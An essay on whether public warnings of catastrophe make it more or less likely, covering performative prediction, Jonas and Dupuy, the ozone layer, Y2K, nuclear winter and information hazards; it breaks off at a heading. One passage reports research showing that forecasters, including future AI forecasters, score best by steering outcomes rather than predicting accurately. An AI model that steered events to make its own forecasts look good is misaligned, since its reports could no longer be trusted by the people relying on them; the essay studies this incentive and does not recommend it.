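# Does publicising catastrophic risks change how likely they are?

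## How a public warning can change the event it warns about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The most discussed examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Humanity could survive such an outcome, and the victims need not be human. Researchers and campaigners publicise both kinds of risk in the hope of making them less likely. Some critics think publicity can make them more likely, for instance by giving dangerous people ideas or by speeding up a race to develop the technology.

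Both camps assume that a forecast can change the future. Economists and sociologists have debated this idea for about a century, mostly in relation to banks, prices and elections, and the basic terms come from their work. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a forecast that makes the predicted event more likely because people act on it, while a self-defeating prophecy makes the event less likely for the same reason.

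The standard illustration is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a bank in 1932 with plenty of cash and sound assets. One Wednesday, an unusual number of depositors turn up because of a rumour that the bank is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so each depositor who believes the rumour has good reason to withdraw their money before the others do. The queue frightens more people into joining it, and by the end of Thursday the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

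Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that start out false. The definition above also covers warnings about real dangers, because such warnings can make those dangers worse. Merton mentioned the opposite case, a prediction that prevents what it predicts, only in a footnote, where he called it a "suicidal prophecy".

He also noticed that after the bank has failed, whoever spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof of having been right all along. When a warning is self-defeating, people heed it, the disaster doesn't happen, and the person who gave the warning looks like a crank. In both cases the outcome alone is a bad guide, because judging the warning requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

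Medical predictions can help prevent or bring about the outcome they predict, depending on how people respond to them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes software that flags patients likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. Staff arrange follow-up care for a flagged patient, the patient stays well, and the prediction turns out to be wrong because staff acted on it. The paper contrasts this with software that estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care, and the patient then dies, as predicted.

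A warning can change the event it warns about only if something receives the forecast and can act on it. That is usually a person, but not necessarily. Merton concluded that the effect is peculiar to human affairs, using the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on astronomers' announcements. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) recounts a counterexample from the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, an automatic fire-control system, which obeys only natural laws.

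### The danger and the talk about the danger

A future catastrophe can affect the present only through people who anticipate it. It is easy to confuse the effect of a possible catastrophe with the effect of discussing it. Merton's bank could have suffered a run in any month of its existence, but the possibility had no effect as long as no depositor thought about it.

Public discussion changes who anticipates an event and what they believe about how likely it is, how soon it might happen, who would be to blame and whether anything would help. Its effect therefore depends a good deal on what people already believed. Merton also gives the example of two governments that both regard war as inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. A newspaper column declaring that war is coming adds little to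 the arms orders of general staffs who have thought so for years, but it may greatly increase the fears of voters who had not thought about it. Anticipation does harm in this example even without the column, so whether the column makes things worse is a separate question.

### A model with one number

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon replied in a paper on election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which the forecaster does not publish and which therefore change nothing, from public ones, which can change events. They then asked when a public prediction can still come true.

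Let q be the probability of the event that the forecaster announces, and let f(q) be the probability that results once people have heard the announcement and reacted. The forecast is accurate when

f(q) = q.

If f is flat, the warning doesn't change how likely the event is. If f slopes downward, louder warnings make the event less likely, and if f slopes upward, they make the event more likely.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that an accurate forecast always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the resulting probability jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a pencil drawing. The drawing is a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to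 the top right. The curve f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. A pencil that traces f without leaving the square or lifting off the paper must therefore touch the diagonal, and a forecast at any point where it does remains accurate after publication.

Suppose that after a forecaster announces a probability q for some disaster, the actual probability becomes f(q) = 0.30 − 0.5q, or zero if q is above 60%, where the formula would give a negative number. If the forecaster announces 30%, people take precautions and the risk falls to 15%. The forecast was too high by a factor of two, but the warning halved the risk. The only accurate announcement is 20%, since 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Announcing 50% would lower the risk further, to 5%, which creates a temptation to exaggerate.

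That last step needs care, because a straight line assumes that people believe a forecast of 50% as readily as one of 20%. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that in the 1954 model, each degree of belief in the forecaster gives a different function and a different accurate forecast. An audience that has caught a forecaster inflating the numbers will react less to the next forecast, which makes the line flatter.

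A warning might raise the risk of a disaster, perhaps by setting off an arms race. If announcing a probability q produces a risk of f(q) = 0.05 + 0.6q, then announcing 30% leads to a risk of 23%, and the forecaster looks roughly right. The accurate announcement would have been 12.5%, since 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.125. Both forecasts would look reasonable afterwards, but the risk is nearly twice as high after the 30% announcement.

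Neither formula directly gives the risk if the forecaster keeps quiet. People have some view of the risk even without an announcement, so silence is not the same as announcing zero. If they would otherwise behave as if the risk were 10%, silence leaves the actual risk at 25% in the first example and 11% in the second. A public warning should be judged against these figures. Compared with silence, a warning of 30% lowers the risk by ten percentage points in the first example and raises it by twelve in the second.

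### Several accurate forecasts, or none

The pencil argument guarantees at least one accurate forecast. It does not guarantee only one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a version of the bank run in which a newspaper publishes the probability q of a run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Their function is

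f(q) = q − 1.5 (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

and it crosses the diagonal at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three are accurate forecasts for the same bank on the same day.

These forecasts behave differently if the newspaper misses them by a little. If it prints 50%, the formula gives 47.6%. If it prints that figure next, the result is about 44.6%, and later editions continue down towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the result is 71.8%, and later editions climb towards 90%. So 10% and 90% are stable outcomes, to which nearby forecasts return, and 60% is a tipping point between them. The newspaper could keep printing either 10% or 90% and be accurate, so it can't choose between them on accuracy alone, even though depositors have strong reason to prefer the safer bank.

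Merton's remedy was to change the function. Deposit insurance guarantees people their money whether or not others withdraw, so a rumour gives them little reason to join a run. He reports that American bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929, and 28 a year in the twelve years after the government set up deposit insurance and passed other banking laws. Some of that fall was presumably because the weakest banks had already closed. Even so, the example is relevant to harmful forecasts because the law removed most of the damage a rumour could do while leaving people free to spread it.

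If a small change in the announced risk can make the actual risk jump, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a government acts only when the announced risk exceeds 20%, and that its action cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. Announcing anything above 20% makes the risk 10%, and announcing 20% or less leaves it at 30%, so every forecast is wrong. Thresholds like this are common. For example, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted results fall below a fixed cutoff.

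Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get round the jump by randomising. In the government example, the forecaster would announce 20% half of the time and slightly more than 20% the other half. The average risk would then be 20%, almost exactly matching the average announcement, but each forecast would still be wrong by ten points. Perdomo constructs a worse case, in which a forecaster who stays close to 50% passes every test of accuracy that does not depend on tiny differences between forecasts, yet conveys nothing because the event remains a coin toss. Had the forecaster announced 0%, the probability would have dropped to 1%.

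The 1954 theorem has other limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Even where an accurate forecast exists, Palacio-Vera observes that finding it requires knowing the entire function, including how far people will believe the announcement. Forecasters could conceivably estimate this from past cases for a price or an election, but human extinction has no past cases, so the theorem offers very little practical help there.

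### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem in software that makes predictions about millions of people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named the field in *Performative Prediction* (2020), where they call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In their opening example, a bank rates a loan applicant as risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

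They generalise the single number in two ways. In place of one announcement q there is a predictive model with parameters θ, which takes in the characteristics of each person and puts out a prediction for each. In place of f there is a "distribution map" D(θ), which gives the whole pattern of characteristics and outcomes that arises once somebody puts the model to use. Accuracy becomes a matter of average error, measured by a loss function ℓ on the data z that the model itself helped to create:

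PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

They call this quantity the performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces, which is the counterpart of f(q) = q. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Stable and optimal models generally differ when the world reacts to the model, although they coincide when it doesn't.

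Stable models matter because ordinary practice tends to lead to them. Engineers deploy a model, collect new data, retrain, and deploy again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges if the loss function is well behaved and the world does not react too strongly to changes in the model. The single-number examples show why the strength of the reaction matters. In the self-defeating case, a forecaster who starts at 30% and then always announces the last observed risk will announce 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75%, and so on, approaching 20%. If people react three times as strongly, so that f(q) = 0.30 − 1.5q with a floor at zero, the forecaster alternates forever between announcing 0% and 30%, and is wrong every time. Both results depend on repeated announcements, but a catastrophe that can happen only once allows no second round and does not even provide a frequency to compare with the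 first announcement.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when predictions can affect outcomes, a forecaster can predict well either by learning how the world is or by steering it towards a state that is easier to predict. Someone who rewards forecasters for accuracy may therefore encourage steering without intending to.

Oesterheld and colleagues worked this out for the scoring rules that people use to encourage honest forecasts, with future AI forecasters especially in mind. One example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When forecasts don't influence the event, forecasters do best under such a rule by reporting their true beliefs. When forecasts do influence the event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring forecast is almost never the accurate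 one. In the self-defeating example, the best-scoring announcement is 27.5%, although the risk is then only 16.25%. The result is much worse in the bank run example. Because the score favours announcements that make the outcome more predictable, a newspaper scores best by announcing that a run is certain, and the probability of a run is then 94.6%.

### One warning, several audiences

A warning about a catastrophic technology reaches several audiences, with very different means of acting on it. Members of the general public can take precautions or put pressure on politicians, but they can also panic or give up. Officials can regulate the technology, or decide that their country must have it before a rival does. Its developers may add safeguards, or conclude from the warning that the technology is powerful and worth building fast. Malicious actors may learn of a weapon they had not considered.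 AI systems trained on the text, a newer audience, might pick up the behaviour it describes.

People within one audience can also react differently. Palacio-Vera divides the actors in his model into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits. If they are told that a road will be jammed, they avoid it, and the jam does not form. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If a report says that most companies in an industry neglect safety, a hermit company will take more care because it expects the others not to, while a tracker company will cut its own safety budget to match theirs. A forecast therefore tends to fail when its audience is mostly hermits and to come true when it is mostly trackers.

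The function f for the world at large is the sum of these reactions, added to whatever the risk would be if nobody reacted. (The audiences also influence one another, as when officials respond to public alarm, so each term has to include those knock-on effects.) Take an invented case with two audiences. Officials respond to a warning in a way that lowers the risk by 0.5q, developers respond in a way that raises it by 0.4q, and without any reaction the risk would be 30%. Then

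f(q) = 0.30 − 0.5q + 0.4q = 0.30 − 0.1q.

Publicly announcing a 30% risk lowers it to 27%, because the officials take 15 points off and the developers put 12 back on. An observer who could somehow measure the total would see only the three-point drop and might conclude that warnings hardly matter. If the forecaster could reach the officials alone, the same announcement would cut the risk to 15%.

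## The case that warnings prevent disasters

People who warn the public about a catastrophe are betting that the reactions that lower the risk will outweigh those that raise it. The best-known philosophical defence of that bet is Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas proposed that, in forecasts about powerful technologies, a prophecy of doom should get more weight than a prophecy of bliss, even when the evidence for both is weak.

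Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, traces Jonas's rule to the premises that technology has become powerful enough to end humanity and that nobody can reliably predict its long-term effects. Jonas concluded that no one may risk humanity's existence on an uncertain venture, however large the possible benefit. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a society that gives up a useful invention because of a false alarm can usually adopt it later.

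Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". People often don't know what they value until they imagine losing it, so he wanted them to work out in some detail how a technology might go wrong and notice what made them recoil. The disaster only had to be possible, not likely, because imagining it was meant to show what was at stake.

Jonas thought people's natural fear of a violent death would mostly be enough to prevent nuclear war. He worried more about slow disasters, especially the ecological damage from growing production, consumption and population, because hardly anyone feels afraid on behalf of people who are not yet born. He therefore argued for a duty to imagine their misfortunes and a further duty to let oneself be frightened by them. He even considered whether governments might have to deceive the public for its own good, as in Plato's "noble lie". Dinneen reads that passage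 as Jonas's own attempt to frighten readers into changing course while they still have the choice.

Günther Anders, who studied with Jonas at Marburg, made the case for alarm through a parable, which the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of warning of a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife may wear, and goes into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah tells them that many have died, and that they are the dead. When they ask when it happened, he answers "Tomorrow". That evening a carpenter knocks at his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false". A roofer soon joins them.

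Dupuy thinks most public warnings fail because people can know that a disaster is coming without believing it. Noah's neighbours, for example, had already heard about the flood many times, so he gave them no new information, and more research would not have helped him. Dupuy objects to the precautionary principle, the policy of acting against grave dangers without waiting for proof, because it treats uncertainty as the main obstacle.

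Dupuy adds that a prophet gets no thanks if the disaster he predicted happens, and that some people may even blame him for it. Jonas had already answered those who mock a prophet when the disaster doesn't happen, saying of such alarmists, "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

### Treating the disaster as fated

Dupuy's own proposal is "enlightened catastrophism", or enlightened doomsaying. He thinks people are complacent partly because they picture the future as a branching tree, with disaster on some branches, and assume they will end up on a safe one. He wants them instead to regard the future as fixed, imagine themselves living after the catastrophe, and look back at what they are doing now. He calls this way of thinking "projected time".

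In a paper for a 2005 Stanford conference, Dupuy used French economic planning as a model. The planners described a future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on, and people's actions then brought it about. This method doesn't work with a disaster. If people believe in the disaster and prevent it, it was never part of the fixed future, and their belief was false. The biblical prophet Jonah had this problem. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) recounts Dupuy's view that Jonah ran away from his mission because he foresaw that the people of Nineveh would repent, God would spare them, and Jonah would look like a false prophet.

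Dupuy's answer is to leave a small chance that prevention fails. He wants people to picture a future catastrophic enough to repel them and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". He writes ε for the small probability of that accident, and claims that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε because it has a probability ε of failing. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe, so people would have nothing to fear.

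The equation f(q) = q, which describes a public forecast that remains accurate after people react to it, roughly expresses Dupuy's argument. Suppose that disaster is certain if people do nothing, that any announced risk above zero makes them take precautions, and that the precautions fail one time in a thousand. Announcing a risk of one in a thousand is then accurate, because people take precautions and that much risk remains. If the precautions never fail, announcing any risk above zero is wrong because it reduces the risk to zero, and announcing zero is wrong because people take no precautions and disaster follows. No forecast is accurate when the chance of failure is exactly zero, which is the jump at ε = 0 that Dupuy compares to indeterminacy in quantum mechanics.

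The translation also exposes a weakness, because real people ignore small risks. If they take precautions only when the announced risk is above 5%, announcing a risk of one in a thousand makes them relax, and again no forecast is accurate. Dupuy would object that ε is not the chance of taking a bad branch, since projected time has no branches and the accident is already written into the future. But it is hard to see why that would frighten people who ignore a risk of one in a thousand.

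According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, Dupuy thinks a theory of time must be consistent and useful, but need not be true. Whether his own theory is useful is partly an empirical question, and the paper gives reasons to doubt that it is. Nearly everyone would have to adopt the same picture of the future, including companies that profit from fossil fuels, and people who notice this may lose heart. The paper also discusses a related criticism from the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, that people daunted by the difficulties may do nothing and hope for good luck. Dupuy concedes that his doctrine is not a blueprint for political action.

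### The ozone layer

The campaign to save the ozone layer is probably the best evidence that a public warning can work. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* in the journal *Nature*. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators because these gases react with almost nothing. For the same reason, Molina and Rowland argued, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, which shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light:

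Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges from the second reaction ready to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any damage. American shoppers nevertheless began to avoid aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. But CFC producers disputed the science, most other governments did little, and demand for refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing.

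In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. The 1974 theory had not predicted a hole over Antarctica, so in this respect the danger was worse than scientists had warned. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed about two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine. Later amendments turned the cut into a near-total phase-out. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

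Scientists understand the chemistry well enough to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

The simulation measures the effect of the treaty, which is not quite the same as the effect of the warning. The warning alone led only to a partial ban on spray cans, and governments might have acted on the ozone hole even if nobody had predicted any ozone loss. But they would have known much less about what to ban. By 1985 scientists had studied the chlorine theory for a decade, and diplomats had just agreed on a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention.

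It also helped that the chemical industry could make substitutes. Dupuy cites an English researcher's "inverse principle", that a community's willingness to admit a risk depends on whether it thinks solutions exist. The ozone case fits this principle well, as do laboratory studies in which frightening messages work better when they include an action people can take.

### The year-2000 computer fault

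Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Newspapers in the 1990s warned of power cuts, failing water supplies and vanishing bank records (Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*). Governments and companies responded by repairing their systems, at an estimated cost of A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide (Quiggin, 2005, *The Y2K scare*).

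The year 2000 reached New Zealand and Australia first, and an hour after midnight the most serious failure reported from either country was a bus ticket machine printing the wrong date. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) "Crisis Averted". Quiggin, an Australian economist who had criticised Y2K spending in print in 1999, thinks the preparations prevented some fairly minor problems and most of the money was wasted. He would have preferred "fix on failure", which means repairing most systems when they break and checking in advance only the few that must never stop.

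His main evidence comes from countries that prepared little. Italy's official year-2000 body did not meet until February 1999. Its head estimated, months before the date change, that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Work there covered only critical systems, and most foreign experts thought it inadequate. In November 1999 a British organisation, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments partly carried out plans to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet the date change caused no evident disruption in Europe, and small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems.

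*A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments* compares the United States with Russia, which *USA Today* had listed among the least prepared countries, and finds the same outcome in both, though for different reasons. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that as 1999 passed without serious incidents, a sceptical minority predicted that nothing much would happen even in countries that had made almost no effort. People who had run the repair programmes were puzzled. "We expected there to be some significant blowouts," a banker on an international year-2000 group says in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

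Defenders of the spending offered several explanations. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping with failures. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that, on the standard account of the fault, countries with a lot of old mainframe software should have suffered most. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, told colleagues that many organisations abroad had been too embarrassed to discuss their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. That is plausible, but failures that organisations could hide would have been much smaller than the collapse people had feared.

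A stronger reply is that late starters benefited from the work of early ones. Quiggin doubts this because engineers supposedly had to check vast numbers of individual devices. His objection is reasonable for lifts and factory equipment but weaker for commercial software, since a company that corrects an accounting package corrects it for its Italian customers too. We therefore can't infer from Italy's experience what would have happened if nobody anywhere had prepared, but it does suggest that much of the later, more exhaustive checking achieved very little.

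A date fault caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in early 2000, giving more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. The American council that coordinated the repairs cited surveys in which over 70% of companies had met year-2000 faults before the new year, almost none of which the public had heard about. The council noted that some people took this as a sign of how widespread the problem was. Quiggin concludes from it that companies could deal with faults as they arose.

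### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

Two warnings about nuclear war reached the American public in late 1983. On 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan described "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. He and his colleagues Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack published the scientific version in *Science* that December. They calculated that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents. On 20 November about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, an ABC television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri.

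President Ronald Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary on 10 October that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". In 1985 he mentioned the nuclear winter research in a newspaper interview as a reason nobody could win a nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The two men signed a treaty abolishing their countries' intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than 80% since its peak in the mid-1980s.

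This evidence is weaker than it looks. Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982, before he saw the film, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. After seeing it, he concluded in his diary that the United States must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, which is compatible with either building more missiles or scrapping them. Gorbachev was speaking long after the event, and he had good economic reasons for wanting to cut arms spending. William Adams and colleagues (1986) surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy, so if the film made a difference, it was probably through its effect on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David.

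The science behind nuclear winter is also disputed. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, says that activist scientists devised the models to terrify world leaders. He points out that smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied. The Canadian evidence is more mixed than he suggests. Pengfei Yu and colleagues (2019) found that sunlight heated the soot and lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, much as the theory requires, but the smoke disappeared about 40% sooner than a standard model predicted. How much a nuclear war would cool the climate remains uncertain. A warning could in principle have made leaders more cautious even if it exaggerated the cold.

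### Telling a prevented disaster from a false alarm

If no disaster follows a warning, that alone is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Dupuy gives a psychological reason why people still conclude that it wasn't. They tend not to believe a catastrophe was possible until it has happened, so successful prevention looks like wasted effort.

An unprepared country that escapes disaster provides much stronger evidence that the danger was not serious than a prepared country that escapes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in 1999 thought there was a 50% chance that the computer fault was serious. If it was serious, a well-prepared country had a 90% chance of escaping major trouble and an unprepared country had a 20% chance. If it was not serious, both were sure to escape. Seeing the well-prepared United States get through the night should lower this person's estimate only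 to 47%, while seeing unprepared Italy get through should lower it to 17%, provided that other countries' repairs did not protect Italy.

Researchers could not test the Montreal Protocol by leaving one country out and seeing whether it lost its ozone, because CFCs spread around the whole planet. But part of the damage had already occurred, and scientists could measure the chlorine responsible and use the known chemistry to simulate the effects of further growth in chlorine. For nuclear war, there is no unwarned world for comparison and no small nuclear winter to measure, so the remaining evidence is the testimony of leaders. A diary entry from the time is better evidence than a recollection seventeen years later.

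The same ambiguity protects people who exaggerate. Quiggin notes that managers who recommended a full year-2000 programme took little personal risk, since they could credit their work if nothing went wrong. Managers who recommended waiting would get modest thanks for saving money and might be blamed for any failure. In the United States, the threat of lawsuits made this worse. People in such a position may over-prepare even if they privately doubt the warning. Neither the Australian nor the American government seriously evaluated the costs and benefits afterwards.

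### When fear moves the danger

A warning can prevent the disaster it describes and still do harm if people avoid that danger by taking on another. Nuclear power is the standard example. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how closing the reactors affected public health. They used hourly records and machine learning to predict how much each power plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants, gas plants and imported electricity had filled most of the gap. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In the published version of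 2022, they estimated the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths. They concluded that the phase-out would seem worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident.

The number of deaths depends on how lethal one takes fine particles to be, and on what Germany would have built otherwise. Supporters of the phase-out say that it hastened the growth of wind and solar power, which would reduce the toll in later years. Still, the basic objection is sound. A government that closes a reactor has to get the electricity from somewhere, and Jonas's rule is little help in choosing where, since there is a bad prognosis for coal as well. (He might have replied that his rule was for threats to humanity as a whole, which neither a reactor accident nor ordinary air pollution is.)

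In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have enormous consequences. They compared society to a chain of amplifiers. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours each receive a signal about a risk, select parts of it, add an interpretation and pass it on. People then respond by avoiding a product, suing a company or demanding new rules, and those responses have further effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and higher costs throughout the American nuclear industry. Signals can also weaken, so that the public takes little notice of a serious hazard such as radon gas in homes.

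Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how a public fear can reinforce itself. Psychologists had found that people judge a danger to be more common if examples come easily to mind. Suppose a few residents say a local factory is poisoning them. Others, with no information of their own, take the complaints as evidence and repeat them. Those with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable, and politicians end up responding to a consensus that rests on very few observations. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who start such cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs". The managers in Quiggin's account resemble the quiet doubters, since they had reason to keep their doubts to themselves in 1999.

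A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Most of the shoppers who gave up spray cans in the 1970s could not have checked the chemistry, and they too relied on what other people said. Kuran and Sunstein wanted expert bodies, partly insulated from public opinion, to set priorities among risks. For the ozone layer, at least, that would not have meant ignoring the public, because by 1985 the experts were as worried as anyone.

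### The apocalypses that did not arrive

Landau-Taylor argues that nuclear winter is one of a series of technological apocalypses that Western societies have believed in since the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In the 1950s people feared "cobalt bombs" that would irradiate the whole planet. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added warnings about pollution and the exhaustion of raw materials. Landau-Taylor estimates that people lose interest in an apocalypse if it hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the prediction.

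The list is a useful corrective, but it mixes several kinds of case. Landau-Taylor includes smog, filthy rivers and CFCs among the problems that industry was well able to solve, but he also reports that most wealthy countries made the necessary improvements compulsory in the 1970s. Those governments acted amid the public alarm he derides, so these warnings may well have worked. Ehrlich's prediction of famines is a better example of a false alarm, because plant breeders had begun the work that raised harvests long before his book appeared.

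Baldwin's case is a problem for both sides. Bombers destroyed cities in the Second World War, as he had feared, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. People had acted on the warnings, and fear of another war had helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, but these did not prevent the war. The historian Uri Bialer has linked the fear of bombing to Britain's reluctance to confront Germany in the 1930s, and that reluctance, if anything, made matters worse.

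Defenders of extinction forecasts also reply that survivors can only look back on forecasts that failed. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call this blind spot the "anthropic shadow". Imagine a thousand planets that each develop ten dangerous technologies. Each technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone on half of the planets, and a 50% chance on the other half. About 452 of the safer planets survive all ten, but on average fewer than one of the riskier planets does. Historians on any surviving planet will find the same record of ten failed prophecies.

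Those historians should still bet that they live on a safer planet, because surviving safer planets outnumber surviving riskier ones by more than 900 to one. Philosophers disagree about whether the same inference is valid for people who know of only one inhabited planet. The reply also covers only extinction. A famine that killed hundreds of millions, or a nuclear war that destroyed most large cities, would have left plenty of people to record it. The absence of such events therefore counts against those who predicted them, unless someone can identify what prevented them.

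## The case that warnings spread dangerous ideas

Jonas and Dupuy wrote for readers who want humanity to survive. A public warning also reaches the few people who would like to kill on a huge scale, and who may learn something useful from it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) called this kind of danger an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises because true information spreads and either causes harm or helps somebody cause it. He left out false information because the ways it does harm are mostly obvious.

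Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. Suppose some parents keep the biscuits in a padlocked cupboard. If they let slip the combination, that is a data hazard, because the children lacked only that specific data. If they mention that people can open cheap padlocks without the combination, that is an idea hazard, because a determined child can work out the rest. Telling the children to keep away from the cupboard is an attention hazard, because it draws their attention to something they already walk past every day. An older brother who helps himself before dinner is a template hazard, because the younger children may copy him without noticing.

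People who warn of catastrophe seldom publish recipes, so they mostly create attention hazards and idea hazards. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has countless options and has to find out which would work best. Experts who discuss a society's worst weaknesses in public shorten that search, and the better they are at finding weaknesses, the more they shorten it. It is no defence that the facts were already in a library, because most of what is in a library gets no attention. (Template hazards matter more for AI systems trained on such warnings.)

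Bostrom accepts that studying existential risk could do more harm than good, though he hopes it does the opposite. He doesn't try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, which would require looking at cases.

### An al-Qaeda message from 1999

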